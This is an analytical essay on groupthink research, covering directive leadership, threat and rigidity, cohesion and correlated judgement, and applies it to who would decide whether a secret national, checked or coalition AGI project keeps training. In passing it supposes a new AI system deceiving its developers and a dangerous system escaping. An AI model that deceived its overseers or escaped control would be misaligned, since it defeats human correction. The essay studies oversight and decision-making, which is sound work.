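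In 1982, Fodor and Smith formed 200 students into 40 groups of five and used personality tests to choose leaders with either a strong or a weak need for power. Groups whose leaders had a strong need for power shared fewer facts and considered fewer proposals. Since the researchers did not tell the leaders how to behave, overacting cannot explain the result, though people who want power may differ in other ways too. The researchers also tried to make some groups more cohesive by offering a reward for the best performance, but this had no effect.

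Leana's experiment, published in 1985, involved 208 students in 52 teams of four. Each team received information about six employees of a business and had 20 minutes to recommend the order in which to lay them off. Directive leaders stated a preferred solution early, while participative leaders encouraged everyone to contribute. Teams with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions and tended to adopt the leader's. The cohesive teams, which had worked together on class projects, mentioned more facts than the other teams, the reverse of what Janis predicted.

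In 1994 Richardson trained one member of each group to lead it either directively or not. Richardson also varied how inclined the members were to conform, but not cohesion. Groups with directive leaders reported more self-censorship and mindguarding, mentioned fewer facts and decided faster. The members' inclination to conform made no difference. This single null result is weak evidence that a project could not protect itself from groupthink simply by hiring independent-minded people. Ahlfinger and Esser's 2001 article *Testing the groupthink model* has the same design and pattern of results, so it probably reports the same experiment and should not count as a fifth experiment.

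The four experiments chose or trained leaders in different ways and used different measures, yet all found effects in the same direction, so a quirk of one procedure is unlikely to have produced the result. The main exception is Moorhead and Montanari's study of business students, in which teams whose leaders promoted a preferred solution discouraged dissent but considered more alternatives. This was one of the more realistic settings, because the leaders emerged naturally from teams that had worked together for about three months.

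Most of this evidence is about the discussion and is of little help in judging the quality of the decision. Flowers did not measure decision quality, and Leana's task had no objectively correct answer. Richardson did measure quality, but leadership style had no reported effect on it. Aldag and Fuller's objection about overlapping definitions also has some force here, though it applies less to the facts that members knew but did not mention, since the definition of a directive leader does not require members to withhold facts.

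### Public agreement and private doubt

Leana also found that teams with directive leaders tended to adopt the leader's solution, but their members agreed with it less in private. Aldag and Fuller's objection does not apply to this result, because a leader can press for a solution without making anyone doubt it. The result looks like the compliance that McCauley found in the Bay of Pigs, rather than the sincere conversion that Janis thought typical of groupthink.

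If the same thing happened in an AGI project, a unanimous endorsement would be very weak evidence about the system. Suppose team heads who believe a system is safe always sign the safety report, while heads with serious doubts sign 30 per cent of the time under an impartial director and 90 per cent under a directive one. A signature then multiplies the odds that the head believes the system is safe by about 3.3 under the impartial director, but by only 1.1 under the directive one. These numbers are invented, but any pressure that makes doubters sign will weaken the evidence in the same way, and the director applying the pressure may not notice.

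Someone outside the chain of command could still recover these doubts by asking each member privately afterwards. It would be best to ask soon, because Leana's students had only just made their decision, whereas officials who have defended one for months may have convinced themselves it was right.

Leana's result has another possible explanation. Students may resent a leader who steers them and so mark down a solution they would otherwise have liked. In that case, the public agreement still exaggerates the members' support, but the members are not hiding any useful objections.

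### Power and silence

Later research looked at how power affects leaders. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013), in *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, put 106 students into 20 teams for a computer simulation of climbing Everest. Team members held different information, including about weather, health and supplies, and teams that failed to share it did worse. The day before the simulation, half of the leaders had written a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone.

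According to their teammates, those leaders did 33 per cent of the talking, against 19 per cent for the other leaders. Teammates also thought them less open to ideas, and their teams achieved 59 per cent of their goals, against 76 per cent for the other teams. The simulation scored performance objectively, which fills part of the gap left by the older experiments. But 20 teams is a small sample, and the researchers measured how much the leaders talked, not whether they pushed a favourite plan.

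In the second experiment, 48 teams of three tried to solve a murder mystery by pooling clues. Only some of the people who had written about power wore a name tag that said "LEADER". The Psychologist reports that teammates saw people who had both the feeling of power and the formal role as talking disproportionately. Tost and colleagues explain that a person can dominate a conversation only if the others, who can always interrupt, allow it, and that people allow it more readily from someone with a title. They also cite field studies in which larger differences in power within a team were associated with less learning and more political conflict. A project director would have far more authority than a name tag gives, including influence over careers, budgets and perhaps security clearances.

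### What student groups cannot show

Two differences suggest that laboratory studies understate deference to leaders. A student who contradicts the leader of a half-hour exercise loses nothing, whereas a senior official may lose access to the President. The student leader also has no record to defend, whereas the President may have been promising the policy for years. But an intelligence chief has resources that a student lacks, including a staff, a reputation and another agency to go back to, and may be able to take an objection to Congress. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Laboratory studies also reveal little about the role of expertise, since a student leader's early preference is a poor guide to the right decision, whereas an experienced director's might be right.

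Aldag and Fuller's 1993 complaint that experimenters had never tested military strategists, managers or politicians was nearly true, but Kyle's 1980 thesis, *Groupthink in decision making*, tested 192 staff members from government and corporate organisations. Groups of four discussed what Canada should do about immigration and capital punishment, while Kyle varied leadership style, cohesion and stress. Two observers rated the discussions, and experts in immigration and law rated the solutions. The results did not support groupthink theory as a whole, but leadership style was the strongest influence on both the atmosphere and the quality of decision-making. Kyle had only moderate success in creating the intended conditions, and the participants were not deciding real policy. Even so, the thesis is the best experimental evidence that leadership style affects group decisions among people other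 than students.

Unlike the experiments, case studies of presidents and their advisers, such as the one by Schafer and Crichlow, examine actual policymakers, but they rely on hindsight. Both kinds of evidence support directive leadership as a condition for groupthink, which justifies more confidence in it than in most of Janis's other conditions.

### Who would lead a secret national project

The director would run a secret national project from day to day, but the President could replace or overrule the director. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the American President, who alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons, because in both cases one person makes decisions that could harm millions. A secret project would give the President similar authority over AGI, except that training would continue unless someone stopped it, whereas a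 nuclear launch requires an order.

By the time of the central decision, both leaders would probably have committed themselves publicly. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A President who launched a project in those terms would have promised to win before seeing any test results. Everyone in the meeting would know that the President hoped to hear the system was safe, although wanting to win does not commit anyone to that view, and a careful director could keep the two questions separate.

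Nobody below the President could overrule the director, and the President would learn about the system mostly from the director. So a leader's preference could narrow the discussion twice, when the project's staff report to the director and again when the director briefs the President.

### Who could overrule the leaders in the other cases

In the checked project, a President who could not force the board to approve a system could still appoint sympathetic members. Hastings-Woodhouse expected that a government project's ultimate goal would probably be to reach AGI before America's adversaries, but she wanted its leaders to be able to abandon that goal if they found compelling evidence that they could not reach it safely. This would be easier if the President promised from the start to build AGI "if we can do it safely", because stopping would then not break the promise.

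In the coalition project that MacAskill proposed for Forethought, the United States would have a majority of 52 per cent, so the American governor, acting on the President's instructions, would be the leader in practice. The other members could argue against another training run but could not vote it down.

The partners would have more power over major decisions such as deployment, because the two-thirds rules would let any four of the other founders block one. Canada, the Netherlands, Japan and Germany, for example, could stop the project from deploying a system that the United States wanted to use. But they could not pass any major decision without American votes, so the rules would not help them against a leader who refused to stop training. MacAskill's suggestion that nobody could decrypt the model weights without the agreement of two-thirds of the founders might give the partners some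 leverage, though how much would depend on whether the next training run needed those weights.

The coalition's leaders would also have commitments to their investors. MacAskill thought that, on current trends, the largest training run would cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and he wanted the project to fund runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He wanted the resulting lead to give the project time to slow down. But a president or prime minister who had persuaded a parliament to spend that much might find it very awkward to justify leaving the computers idle.

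At today's companies, the chief executive normally leads the group that makes the decisions and is often a founder whose public reputation depends on building advanced AI. Gibbons names OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as examples of individuals who make such decisions. A board can formally overrule its chief executive, but the best-known attempt failed. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him. Anthropic announced in 2023 that a trust whose members had no financial stake in the company would choose a growing share of its directors. The trust might restrain a chief executive, but there is no public example of it stopping a training run.

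### Whether stopping takes a strong leader

Some people might welcome a directive leader because they think stopping a huge project requires one. The staff would be enthusiastic, contractors would have orders to fill, and rivals would be catching up, so there would be pressure to continue. A committee might still be debating whether to stop when the next training run finished.

Some evidence for this comes from real elites. Peterson and colleagues compared the top teams of seven large companies at a successful moment and an unsuccessful one. They found strong, opinionated leaders in the successful teams, and debate that had degenerated into factionalism in the unsuccessful ones. But they worked from historical accounts, whose writers may call a leader strong after a success and domineering after a failure.

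*A Directive Leadership Style in Group Decision Making Can Be Both Virtue and Vice* (Peterson, 1997) distinguishes leaders who advocate a favoured solution from leaders who regulate how the group reaches its decision. Control of the process strongly predicted how well groups worked and what they achieved. Advocacy was related to far fewer outcomes, and less consistently, and Peterson concluded that existing advice exaggerated its dangers. This weakens Janis's case against leaders who state their preferences. It also shows that a leader can be firm without being partial, for example by refusing to end a meeting until everyone has described the worst evidence they know of.

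Groups may also benefit from having several strong members. In a 1985 experiment that Esser reviews, Callaway, Marriott and Esser formed groups of students with dominant personalities. These groups disagreed more openly, took longer and made better decisions than groups of less dominant students. This supports appointing several people who are hard to intimidate rather than a single domineering person.

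A leader who has the power to stop a project may also be reluctant to use it. Kennedy could have cancelled the Bay of Pigs invasion, but he let it go ahead, and a President who has promised to win the race to AGI may be just as reluctant. The objection is therefore a good argument for letting a leader halt a project alone, as Hastings-Woodhouse's design does, but not for letting the same leader continue it alone. If one person wrongly halts the project, it might lose its lead, which advocates of racing would consider very serious. But colleagues would usually have a chance to reverse the halt, while they might not be able to reverse the escape of a dangerous system.

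### Scores for directive leadership

| Case | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secret national project | Met | The President and director would have public commitments to success, and nobody else could overrule them |
| Checked national project | Partly met | The President appoints the board and may press for approval, but cannot order it |
| Coalition project | Partly met | Partners can block deployment, but the United States can decide alone to continue training |
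| Separate companies | Met | Chief executives dominate most companies, and boards have rarely managed to restrain them |

The score for separate companies is less certain than the others because few outsiders know how the chief executives run their meetings, and one or two may be careful to speak last. The score also does not reflect the number of leaders. Merging companies that already have directive leaders would make the country depend on one leader's preference instead of several. Several leaders are less likely to all make the same mistake about the same system, unless they are all committed to the same race.

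## External threat and stress

Janis thought frightened groups would find it hardest to resist a leader's preference. His condition of external threat combines danger with little hope of a better solution than the leader's. People who see several ways out of danger have a reason to compare them, but if they see only the leader's, doubting it only makes them more anxious, so they turn to one another for reassurance. Janis saw the symptoms of groupthink largely as a mutual effort to keep up self-esteem and stay calm. For example, a shared feeling of invulnerability makes the risk seem smaller.

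Stress can also come from inside the group, when recent failures, overwhelming tasks or moral dilemmas lower members' self-esteem. President Johnson's advisers on Vietnam show how failure can strengthen agreement. In the autumn of 1964, some of them predicted that six weeks of air strikes would bring North Vietnam to peace talks. When someone asked what would happen if the strikes failed, the answer was that another four weeks would certainly work. After each later setback, the group agreed that a little more effort would prove the policy right.

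The leaders of an AGI project could react to a bad safety test in the same way, by agreeing that one more round of corrective training would fix the system. They would face the other two internal stressors even if nothing had gone wrong. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a very advanced system is safe, and the leaders might believe that building one and leaving it to a rival would each endanger millions of people.

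### A threat to the group's reputation

In most early groupthink experiments, students discussed an imaginary crisis and faced no consequences for handling it badly. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues instead threatened something students cared about, which was looking competent.

In their first experiment, they put 180 undergraduates into groups of three. Each group advised a factory whose output of car instrument panels had fallen because work was piling up in front of Joe, an ageing worker. Coders scored the advice from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers, which the case materials ruled out, scored 1. Taking Joe off the line, which groups tend to settle on, scored 3. Rotating the workers every hour so that work could not pile up scored 7.

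The experimenters told half the groups that they were filming them and would show the recordings of badly functioning groups in training classes on campus and in companies. They told the other groups that the exercise was only a pilot, and used no camera. They also varied cohesion. Half the groups wore name tags with a group name such as "Barracuda" and spent five minutes listing what they had in common, while the others listed their differences. The average scores were:

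| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Groups with only threat or only cohesion gave better advice, but groups with both gave advice about as bad as groups with neither. No earlier experiment had shown that a combination of Janis's conditions made a decision worse. However, the difference between cohesive groups with and without the threat was not statistically significant, and the threatened groups did not report feeling more threatened overall. The symptoms of groupthink were also not strongest in the groups with both conditions. Members of threatened groups listed more favourable thoughts about their solution, which suggests rationalisation, but they also said they were less annoyed by dissent.

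A small second experiment tested whether the name tags and the discussion produced cohesion. They did on two established questionnaires, but not on the questions used in the first experiment.

The third experiment tested the team's prediction that a threatened group thinks better if it can fail without disgrace. The researchers made all 41 groups cohesive. Groups that faced no threat scored 3.66, and groups that expected the experimenters to use their recordings as bad examples scored 2.17. Other groups faced the same threat while music played in the background. The experimenters told these groups that the music would probably distract them, and put up a sign, visible to the camera, saying that distracting music was playing. These groups scored 3.68.

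In a pretest with 40 groups, the music alone made no difference, so the excuse probably caused the improvement. Haste does not explain the poor decisions, because the threatened groups without an excuse took about 26 minutes, compared with 20 for the unthreatened groups. The result needs replication because each condition had only about 14 groups. If it holds, it would support Turner and colleagues' warning that some of Janis's remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or calling in outside experts, could make groupthink worse if they made the group feel more exposed.

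### Why the historical cases found so little

The case studies, by contrast, give little support for an effect of stress. Tetlock's causal model showed only a weak effect, and stress made very little difference in the 31 decisions Schafer and Crichlow studied. After studying the Challenger launch, Moorhead and two colleagues wanted the theory to give time pressure a bigger role, but Esser notes that time pressure did not predict groupthink in either McCauley's or Tetlock's cases.

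The first Turner experiment suggests one way to reconcile the two bodies of evidence. Averaged over cohesive and other groups, the threatened groups scored 3.13 and the unthreatened groups 2.86, so a researcher who ignored cohesion would have found that threat hardly mattered. But this does not fully explain the historical results, because presidents' inner circles are usually fairly cohesive, and cohesive groups are the ones threat should harm.

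A better explanation may be that the researchers were studying different kinds of threat. An international crisis endangers a country, while Turner's camera endangered the group's reputation. A group can face one threat without much of the other. In 1961, Castro posed little danger to Kennedy's advisers, but Kennedy feared the embarrassment of disbanding the exile force. If so, an analyst should ask both how dangerous the group's enemy is and how humiliating it would be for the group to change course. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it on real decisions.

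### Threat and rigidity

In 1981 Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed a broader theory, called threat rigidity. They argued that a threat makes individuals, groups and organisations take in less information and concentrate control in fewer hands, which pushes them towards the response they have learned best. That response can be sensible when circumstances change slowly, because it has usually worked before, but it is dangerous when they change so much that past experience no longer applies.

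Staw and his colleagues also thought that threat might matter more than cohesion in Janis's cases, since all of them involved an external threat. They predicted that members who blame the threat on an outsider and expect to win would rally round the leader and ignore unusual suggestions. If members blame their own organisation or expect to lose, cohesion would fall, dissent would appear and the leader's position would weaken. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, the argument came from a review of older research, and much of the evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s.

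Later experiments give the theory mixed support. The strongest results come from *Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?* (Kamphuis, 2010), a presentation of research for the Dutch institute TNO. Twenty-six teams of three civilians planned a military evacuation, with each member holding different information. Half the teams worked in a chamber where they believed the oxygen might fall to the level found at 6,000 metres, and a physician had warned them of headaches, vomiting and fainting. The oxygen never changed, but the leaders of these teams controlled more and consulted less than those in the other teams. Their members deliberated less, overlooked more messages and made far more errors in their plans. The difference in errors was about twice the typical spread between teams in the same condition, which is very large for this kind of research.

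Kamphuis ran a second study with 58 teams of officer cadets, and trained some of the teams beforehand on which member knew what. Threat harmed coordination only in the untrained teams. Rigidity may therefore be more a problem that a project could prepare for than a fixed human reaction.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (1991), contradicts part of the theory. Driskell and Salas told some of 78 men at a US Navy technical school that they would work during a tear-gas drill, and that only their own final answers would count for the team. Each man judged which of two patterns contained more white, saw that his partner usually disagreed, and could then change his answer. The partner, who appeared on video, was either a lieutenant or an ordinary seaman. Under stress, men kept their own answer less often, falling from 73 to 60 per cent of the time when they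 outranked their partner and from 57 to 41 per cent when their partner outranked them.

Stress therefore made superiors listen more, whereas the theory predicts that they will listen less. It also made subordinates defer even more. If an AGI project's staff reacted the same way, a frightened director might be willing to hear bad news but have nobody willing to insist on it. However, the task was very artificial, because the partners never spoke and the patterns had no right answer.

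Expertise can also affect who has influence in a crisis. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* reports an experiment with 40 teams, each made up of a leader, an expert and a member without power. Participants were more likely to name the expert as the most influential person if the expert was competent. Otherwise, influence tended to go to the leader. This is encouraging for a project full of good scientists, provided the others can tell which of them are right about a system nobody has built before.

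Only one of these laboratory studies involved a rival group. Rempel and Fisher (1997), in *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict*, observed 31 groups in a simulated conflict over values and scarce resources. Groups whose sense of threat rose sharply became worse at solving problems, whether their cohesion rose or stayed the same. Groups that were already cohesive and became more so also got worse, however much the threat rose. Rempel and Fisher measured how threatened people felt and did not assign the threat at random, so groups may have felt more threatened because they were struggling.

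The experiments justify some concern about threat, but little confidence about which threats are harmful. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about four decades of research. They found that scholars had used threat rigidity widely but developed it little, and urged researchers to clarify which kinds of threat make people rigid.

### Why a race is hard to pause

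Research on companies suggests how rivalry with China might affect an AGI project. In 2005 the management scholar Clark Gilbert argued that organisations facing abrupt change have two kinds of inertia, one in what they spend money on and one in how they work. According to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, he found that managers who see the change as a threat overcome the inertia in spending but become more rigid in how they work. A government that saw Chinese AI as a grave threat might likewise fund an AGI project quickly, then cling to the project's original routines, which could include safety tests that no longer suit its newest systems.

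Race rhetoric would also make any pause look like a broken promise. Critics could point to the days lost, and nobody could count the disasters the pause had prevented. The project's leaders would therefore face both the danger from China and the sort of threat to their reputation that harmed decisions in Turner's experiments.

The main counterargument is that a bigger lead makes it safer to stop. Forethought's researchers accept that speeding up American development could reduce racing, because a country that is far ahead has room to slow down later. If the leaders wanted to pause for three months, and their intelligence agencies thought the American lead was equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months, the pause would have a one-in-four chance of using up the lead. If merging the companies' computing power added six months, the lead would be between six and 18 months, so the pause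 could not use it up.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that China does not react. China might centralise its own development and might also, as Forethought's researchers suggest, blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A merged American project might also become less inventive. If these effects cancelled five of the six added months, the chance that the pause would use up the lead would be one in six, only slightly lower than before the merger.

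A lead also helps only if the project's leaders are willing to give up some of it. Before starting, a project could agree on which test results would trigger a pause and how much of its lead it would give up. Without such a commitment, leaders who feel threatened may respond to each gain in their lead by trying to extend it further.

### The missile gap

The leaders' fear would depend on what they believed about their rival, and governments have badly misjudged their rivals before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November, the secret Gaither Report warned President Eisenhower of a coming Soviet advantage in missiles. American intelligence forecast that the Soviets might have several hundred ICBMs as early as 1959 and thousands in the 1960s. Such a force might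 have destroyed most of America's bombers on the ground, leaving the country unable to retaliate.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* he recalled working 70-hour weeks among brilliant colleagues who believed they were saving the world. Neither he nor another young economist joined RAND's generous pension plan, because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

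By 1961 better intelligence showed that the missile gap did not exist. Ellsberg wrote that the Soviets had four ICBMs, at a single site, while the United States had about 40. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but he had chosen not to build them in large numbers. By then the fear had helped justify a large American build-up and had become politically useful, since Kennedy had campaigned on the gap in 1960. When McNamara told reporters early in 1961 that there was no gap, the White House publicly contradicted him.

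The missile gap shows how secrecy and fear can support each other, though it was not a clear case of groupthink, because several agencies produced the estimates and the Air Force had an interest in high ones. Analysts with access to highly classified figures were sure they knew more than the public, but the figures were wrong and outsiders could not check them. Ellsberg realised afterwards that the new estimate also undermined his belief that the Soviets were bent on conquest, because it implied they had passed up their only chance of a decisive advantage. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had similarly feared a German bomb that Germany was not seriously trying to build.

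Groups can also underestimate a rival. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. An AGI project therefore could not assume that a frightening estimate was exaggerated and would have to keep checking. Janis gave similar advice to groups dealing with a rival, recommending that they spend a whole session, if necessary, on the rival's warning signals and possible intentions.

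### Would the fear of China be accurate?

China's AI companies are real competitors. In late 2026 the best Chinese models that outsiders could test were some months behind the best American ones, and American companies had access to far more computing power. Fears that China had already overtaken the United States would therefore probably be exaggerated, but it could catch up during a long pause. A lead of some months might allow a three-month delay, but not a year of alignment research.

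These comparisons leave out unreleased systems and the Chinese government's intentions, both of which would matter to the project's leaders. Like the American companies, a Chinese company or a secret state programme might keep its strongest models for internal use, so a comparison of public models could be wrong in either direction. A country can also have excellent AI companies without gambling on reaching AGI first, just as the Soviet Union could build ICBMs but did not build hundreds.

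A secret American project would also make its own estimates of China's progress less reliable, because it might prompt China to hide more and leave intelligence agencies to fill the gaps with guesses. Worse, the merger could provoke China to respond in kind, creating the race the project's leaders feared.

### A coalition with no rival

The coalition MacAskill proposed would still have a rival, since China is not among its founders. The coalition's members would control much of the supply chain for advanced chips, so its lead might be larger than that of a purely American project, and its leaders might find it easier to wait.

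If China joined, or accepted a verified agreement to stop training its most advanced models, the external threat would largely disappear. More importantly, waiting would become a sensible alternative to the leader's plan, which would remove the second part of Janis's condition. The project's members could still fear failure after spending enormous sums, and Turner's student groups made bad decisions without any enemy. If members blamed one another for the project's troubles, the threat-rigidity theory would predict quarrels and weak leadership instead of too much agreement. A coalition without a rival would also have to worry about a member leaving with what it had learned.

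### Scores for external threat

| Case | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secret national project | Met | The rivalry with China would justify the project and make a pause look like defeat |
| Checked national project | Partly met | The board would judge only safety, but its members would know about the rivalry |
| Coalition project | Partly met | China would remain a rival, but the coalition could have a larger lead |
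| Separate companies | Met | Each company fears its domestic competitors as well as foreign ones |

The score for separate companies reflects commercial fear, which may be as strong as fear of a foreign power. A company that pauses can lose customers, staff and investors within months. A merger would remove this pressure, but teams inside the single project might still compete, and fear of China might grow.

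Temporary low self-esteem, Janis's other situational condition, would be partly met in all four cases. Any group doing this work would face a difficult task and a moral dilemma, but its members would have been very successful and might have had no recent failure to shake them. Raven thought Nixon's aides had little political self-esteem because none of them had ever won an election. The senior staff of a secret project would also owe their positions to the President, which might make them more eager for his approval. The checked project has the best protection, because its board could refuse permission by citing a rule that requires adequate evidence. The rule would give people a respectable explanation for a result that might otherwise embarrass them, as the music did in Turner's experiment.

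## Cohesion and similarity among members, including AI staff

Janis expected a threat to produce groupthink only in a close group, because people can reassure one another only if they care what the others think. His main principle of groupthink was that the friendlier and more spirited a group of policymakers is, the more likely groupthink is to replace independent thinking. Homogeneity, the similarity of members' backgrounds, beliefs and assumptions, is a separate condition, since strangers who learned the same methods from the same teachers can make the same mistake without ever meeting, and old friends may disagree about almost everything.

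### Why Janis made cohesion necessary

Janis argued that members of a close group go easy on their colleagues' ideas, even in their own thoughts, because they want to protect the group's harmony. He thought they also come to see loyalty as sticking to the policy the group has already chosen, even when it is failing and troubles their consciences. He used this to explain why several presidents' inner circles had let bad plans through. Close groups should otherwise be good at criticising themselves if, as he believed, their members have less reason to fear speaking up.

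Limited dissent can survive in such a group. President Johnson's advisers made a doubter feel at home as long as he kept his doubts from outsiders and did not challenge the group's basic assumptions. When Bill Moyers, one of these doubters, arrived at a meeting, Johnson greeted him as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Turner and colleagues note that Janis thought such limited objections let members believe they tolerate dissent. An AGI project could have a well-liked head of safety whose objections to particular tests always get a hearing, but who never asks whether the next training run should happen.

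### What happened when researchers tested it

The leadership experiments that varied cohesion found no harm from it. Other researchers tried to make groups of students cohesive by telling members, falsely, that their attitudes or personalities matched. In a 1978 experiment by Courtright, groups discussed how a university should recruit students. The groups that believed their members were compatible and had been told to cooperate and examine few ideas voiced the least disagreement, as Janis would have predicted, but their solutions were no worse than the other groups'.

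Callaway and Esser also found no effect in 1984 when they told students that their groups were compatible or incompatible. When they re-sorted the groups by how cohesive members said they felt, the moderately cohesive groups had made the best decisions and the most cohesive groups were the most confident. This second comparison is weaker evidence than the first, because the way the discussion went may have made members feel close or confident.

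In a 1994 meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies, Brian Mullen and three colleagues found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, as Esser reports. Their data suggested that cohesion could still do harm when the group was large and its members were attached to one another personally rather than to the task or the group's reputation. Nine studies are too few to establish this, but the distinction between liking and commitment makes sense, because members who want the task done well have a reason to point out mistakes they might otherwise let pass to keep a friend.

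*In no uncertain terms* (Ritter, Pritz and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 18 groups of six drew cards from four stacks over 30 rounds. The best stack paid 30 cents on 80 per cent of draws, and the worst paid 10 cents on 20 per cent. Players could not talk, but they saw which stacks the others had chosen. In half the groups, players also earned 3 cents for each groupmate who chose the same stack, which gave them a reason to stay together even on a poor one.

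The researchers expected these groups to stop exploring too soon. Instead they explored for longer, about 13.6 rounds against 10.8, and chose about as well, though they picked a safe but mediocre stack more often. In a similar experiment with 96 people, who moved around a shared playing field, cohesion also made no difference to whether groups found the best option. The researchers thought the task was probably too easy for cohesion to matter. It was also much more forgiving than the central decision would be, since the leaders of an AGI project would not get 30 tries with immediate feedback.

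These experiments may also have missed an effect because students, unlike a president's advisers, have little to lose by leaving their group. Turner and colleagues cite another possibility, suggested by the psychologist Ivan Steiner, that Janis had cause and effect the wrong way round and closeness is a sign that a group has already stopped arguing.

Turner's own experiment is the best evidence for keeping cohesion in the analysis, since cohesive groups made poor decisions when something threatened their reputation. On questionnaires, members of cohesive groups said they were more comfortable raising objections, which should help. But they were also somewhat more confident in their solutions and rated them less risky, at 2.2 on a seven-point scale against 3.0 in the other groups. An AGI project whose leaders spoke freely but underestimated the danger would be only partly protected. The evidence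 does not support Janis's claim that cohesion is necessary for groupthink, but cohesion may still make other faults worse.

### How similar people make the same mistake

Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, distinguish two ways members of a group can lack independence. They may be alike from the start, or they may adapt to one another as they talk. Janis's concurrence-seeking is a form of adaptation. A leader can reduce adaptation by asking members for their opinions separately, but this does not reduce their initial similarity. Members of the same political party, for example, are likely to interpret the news the same way whether or not they discuss it.

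The historical studies by McCauley and by Schafer and Crichlow had conflicting results on homogeneity. None of the 11 laboratory studies that Esser reviewed compared groups of similar people with mixed groups, though in some the researchers told students that they were alike. The strongest argument for worrying about similarity is therefore statistical and does not depend on groupthink theory.

Suppose n judges each estimate the same quantity, such as the probability that a new system will deceive its developers. Each judge's error has variance s² (a measure of how large the errors typically are), and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the judges' average estimate is:

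s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent judges would have a variance of s²/m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the number of independent judges that the whole panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 judges and r = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7, so the panel is worth about 3.3 independent judges. Adding more judges cannot raise the effective number above 1/r, which here is also about 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind for sources whose errors are related.

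| Judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At r = 0.3, increasing the panel from 10 judges to 1,000 adds the equivalent of only about 0.6 of an independent judge. Adding one equally accurate outsider, whose errors were unrelated to theirs, would add the equivalent of one. For that full gain, the outsider's judgement would need about 23 per cent of the weight in the final estimate when combined with those of the 1,000 judges. A simple average of all 1,001 people would give it 0.1 per cent.

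The formula also applies to cases between the two extremes discussed under insulation, where five leaders each put the odds of a system being safe at 4 to 1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, their combined odds are about 23 to 1, or a probability of 96 per cent. This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that the leaders are equally accurate.

The formula may oversimplify the case for diversity, because it assumes the group can combine its members' estimates sensibly. Bang and Frith warn that very different people may be unable to agree on anything, or may misjudge which of them to trust. People find it hard to judge the reliability of someone unlike themselves, so they use shortcuts such as how long the person can talk about a subject. Small groups also tend to give everyone's opinion equal weight, even when some members are plainly less competent.

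Similar preferences can be as harmful as similar beliefs, because discussion tends to strengthen whatever most members already favour. In a group with mixed preferences, the differences tend to even out.

### The people who would run a project

The people likely to run an AGI project already have much in common. Senior researchers at the leading AI companies mostly work on the same kind of model, read the same papers and use many of the same tests. They also tend to believe that someone should build AGI, since people who reject the idea rarely apply for the jobs. Many own shares that would lose value if development stopped. A shared financial stake can bias their judgments in the same direction, even if they never discuss a decision.

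Some of the companies' leaders also have close personal ties. Anthropic's founders worked together at OpenAI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and president, Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister. Such people may know one another well enough to argue frankly, as Turner's cohesive students said they could. But they may also find it very painful to conclude that the project they left their old jobs to build should stop.

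In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how quickly a company can unite behind its leader. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The letter helped to bring him back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had taken part in the dismissal, but he also signed the letter and publicly said he regretted his role.

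The letter is good evidence of solidarity but does not show what caused it. Some employees were surely loyal to Altman or afraid that their work would collapse. Many also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that would have valued the company at about $86 billion. People also feel pressure to sign a letter that nearly everyone else has signed. The staff might divide more evenly on the central decision, since this dispute was not openly about whether a particular system was safe. But directors who wanted to stop a training run would have to consider that almost the entire workforce had once threatened to leave.

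Some employees dissent, and the most committed of them often leave. Anthropic began when a group left OpenAI over its direction. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to products. Each departure makes the remaining staff more alike, but today those who leave can take their ideas to a rival and test them on its systems. If a government merged the companies, people who left the project would have nowhere else in the country to work on the most advanced models.

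A merger would initially bring a wider range of views into one organisation. As an invented example, suppose errors have a correlation of 0.5 between colleagues at the same company and 0.2 between people at different companies. A large panel from one company would then be no more accurate than two independent judges. A large panel drawn equally from three companies would have an average correlation of 0.3, so it could match up to 3.3 independent judges. Some gain is likely in practice if the companies have different habits and methods.

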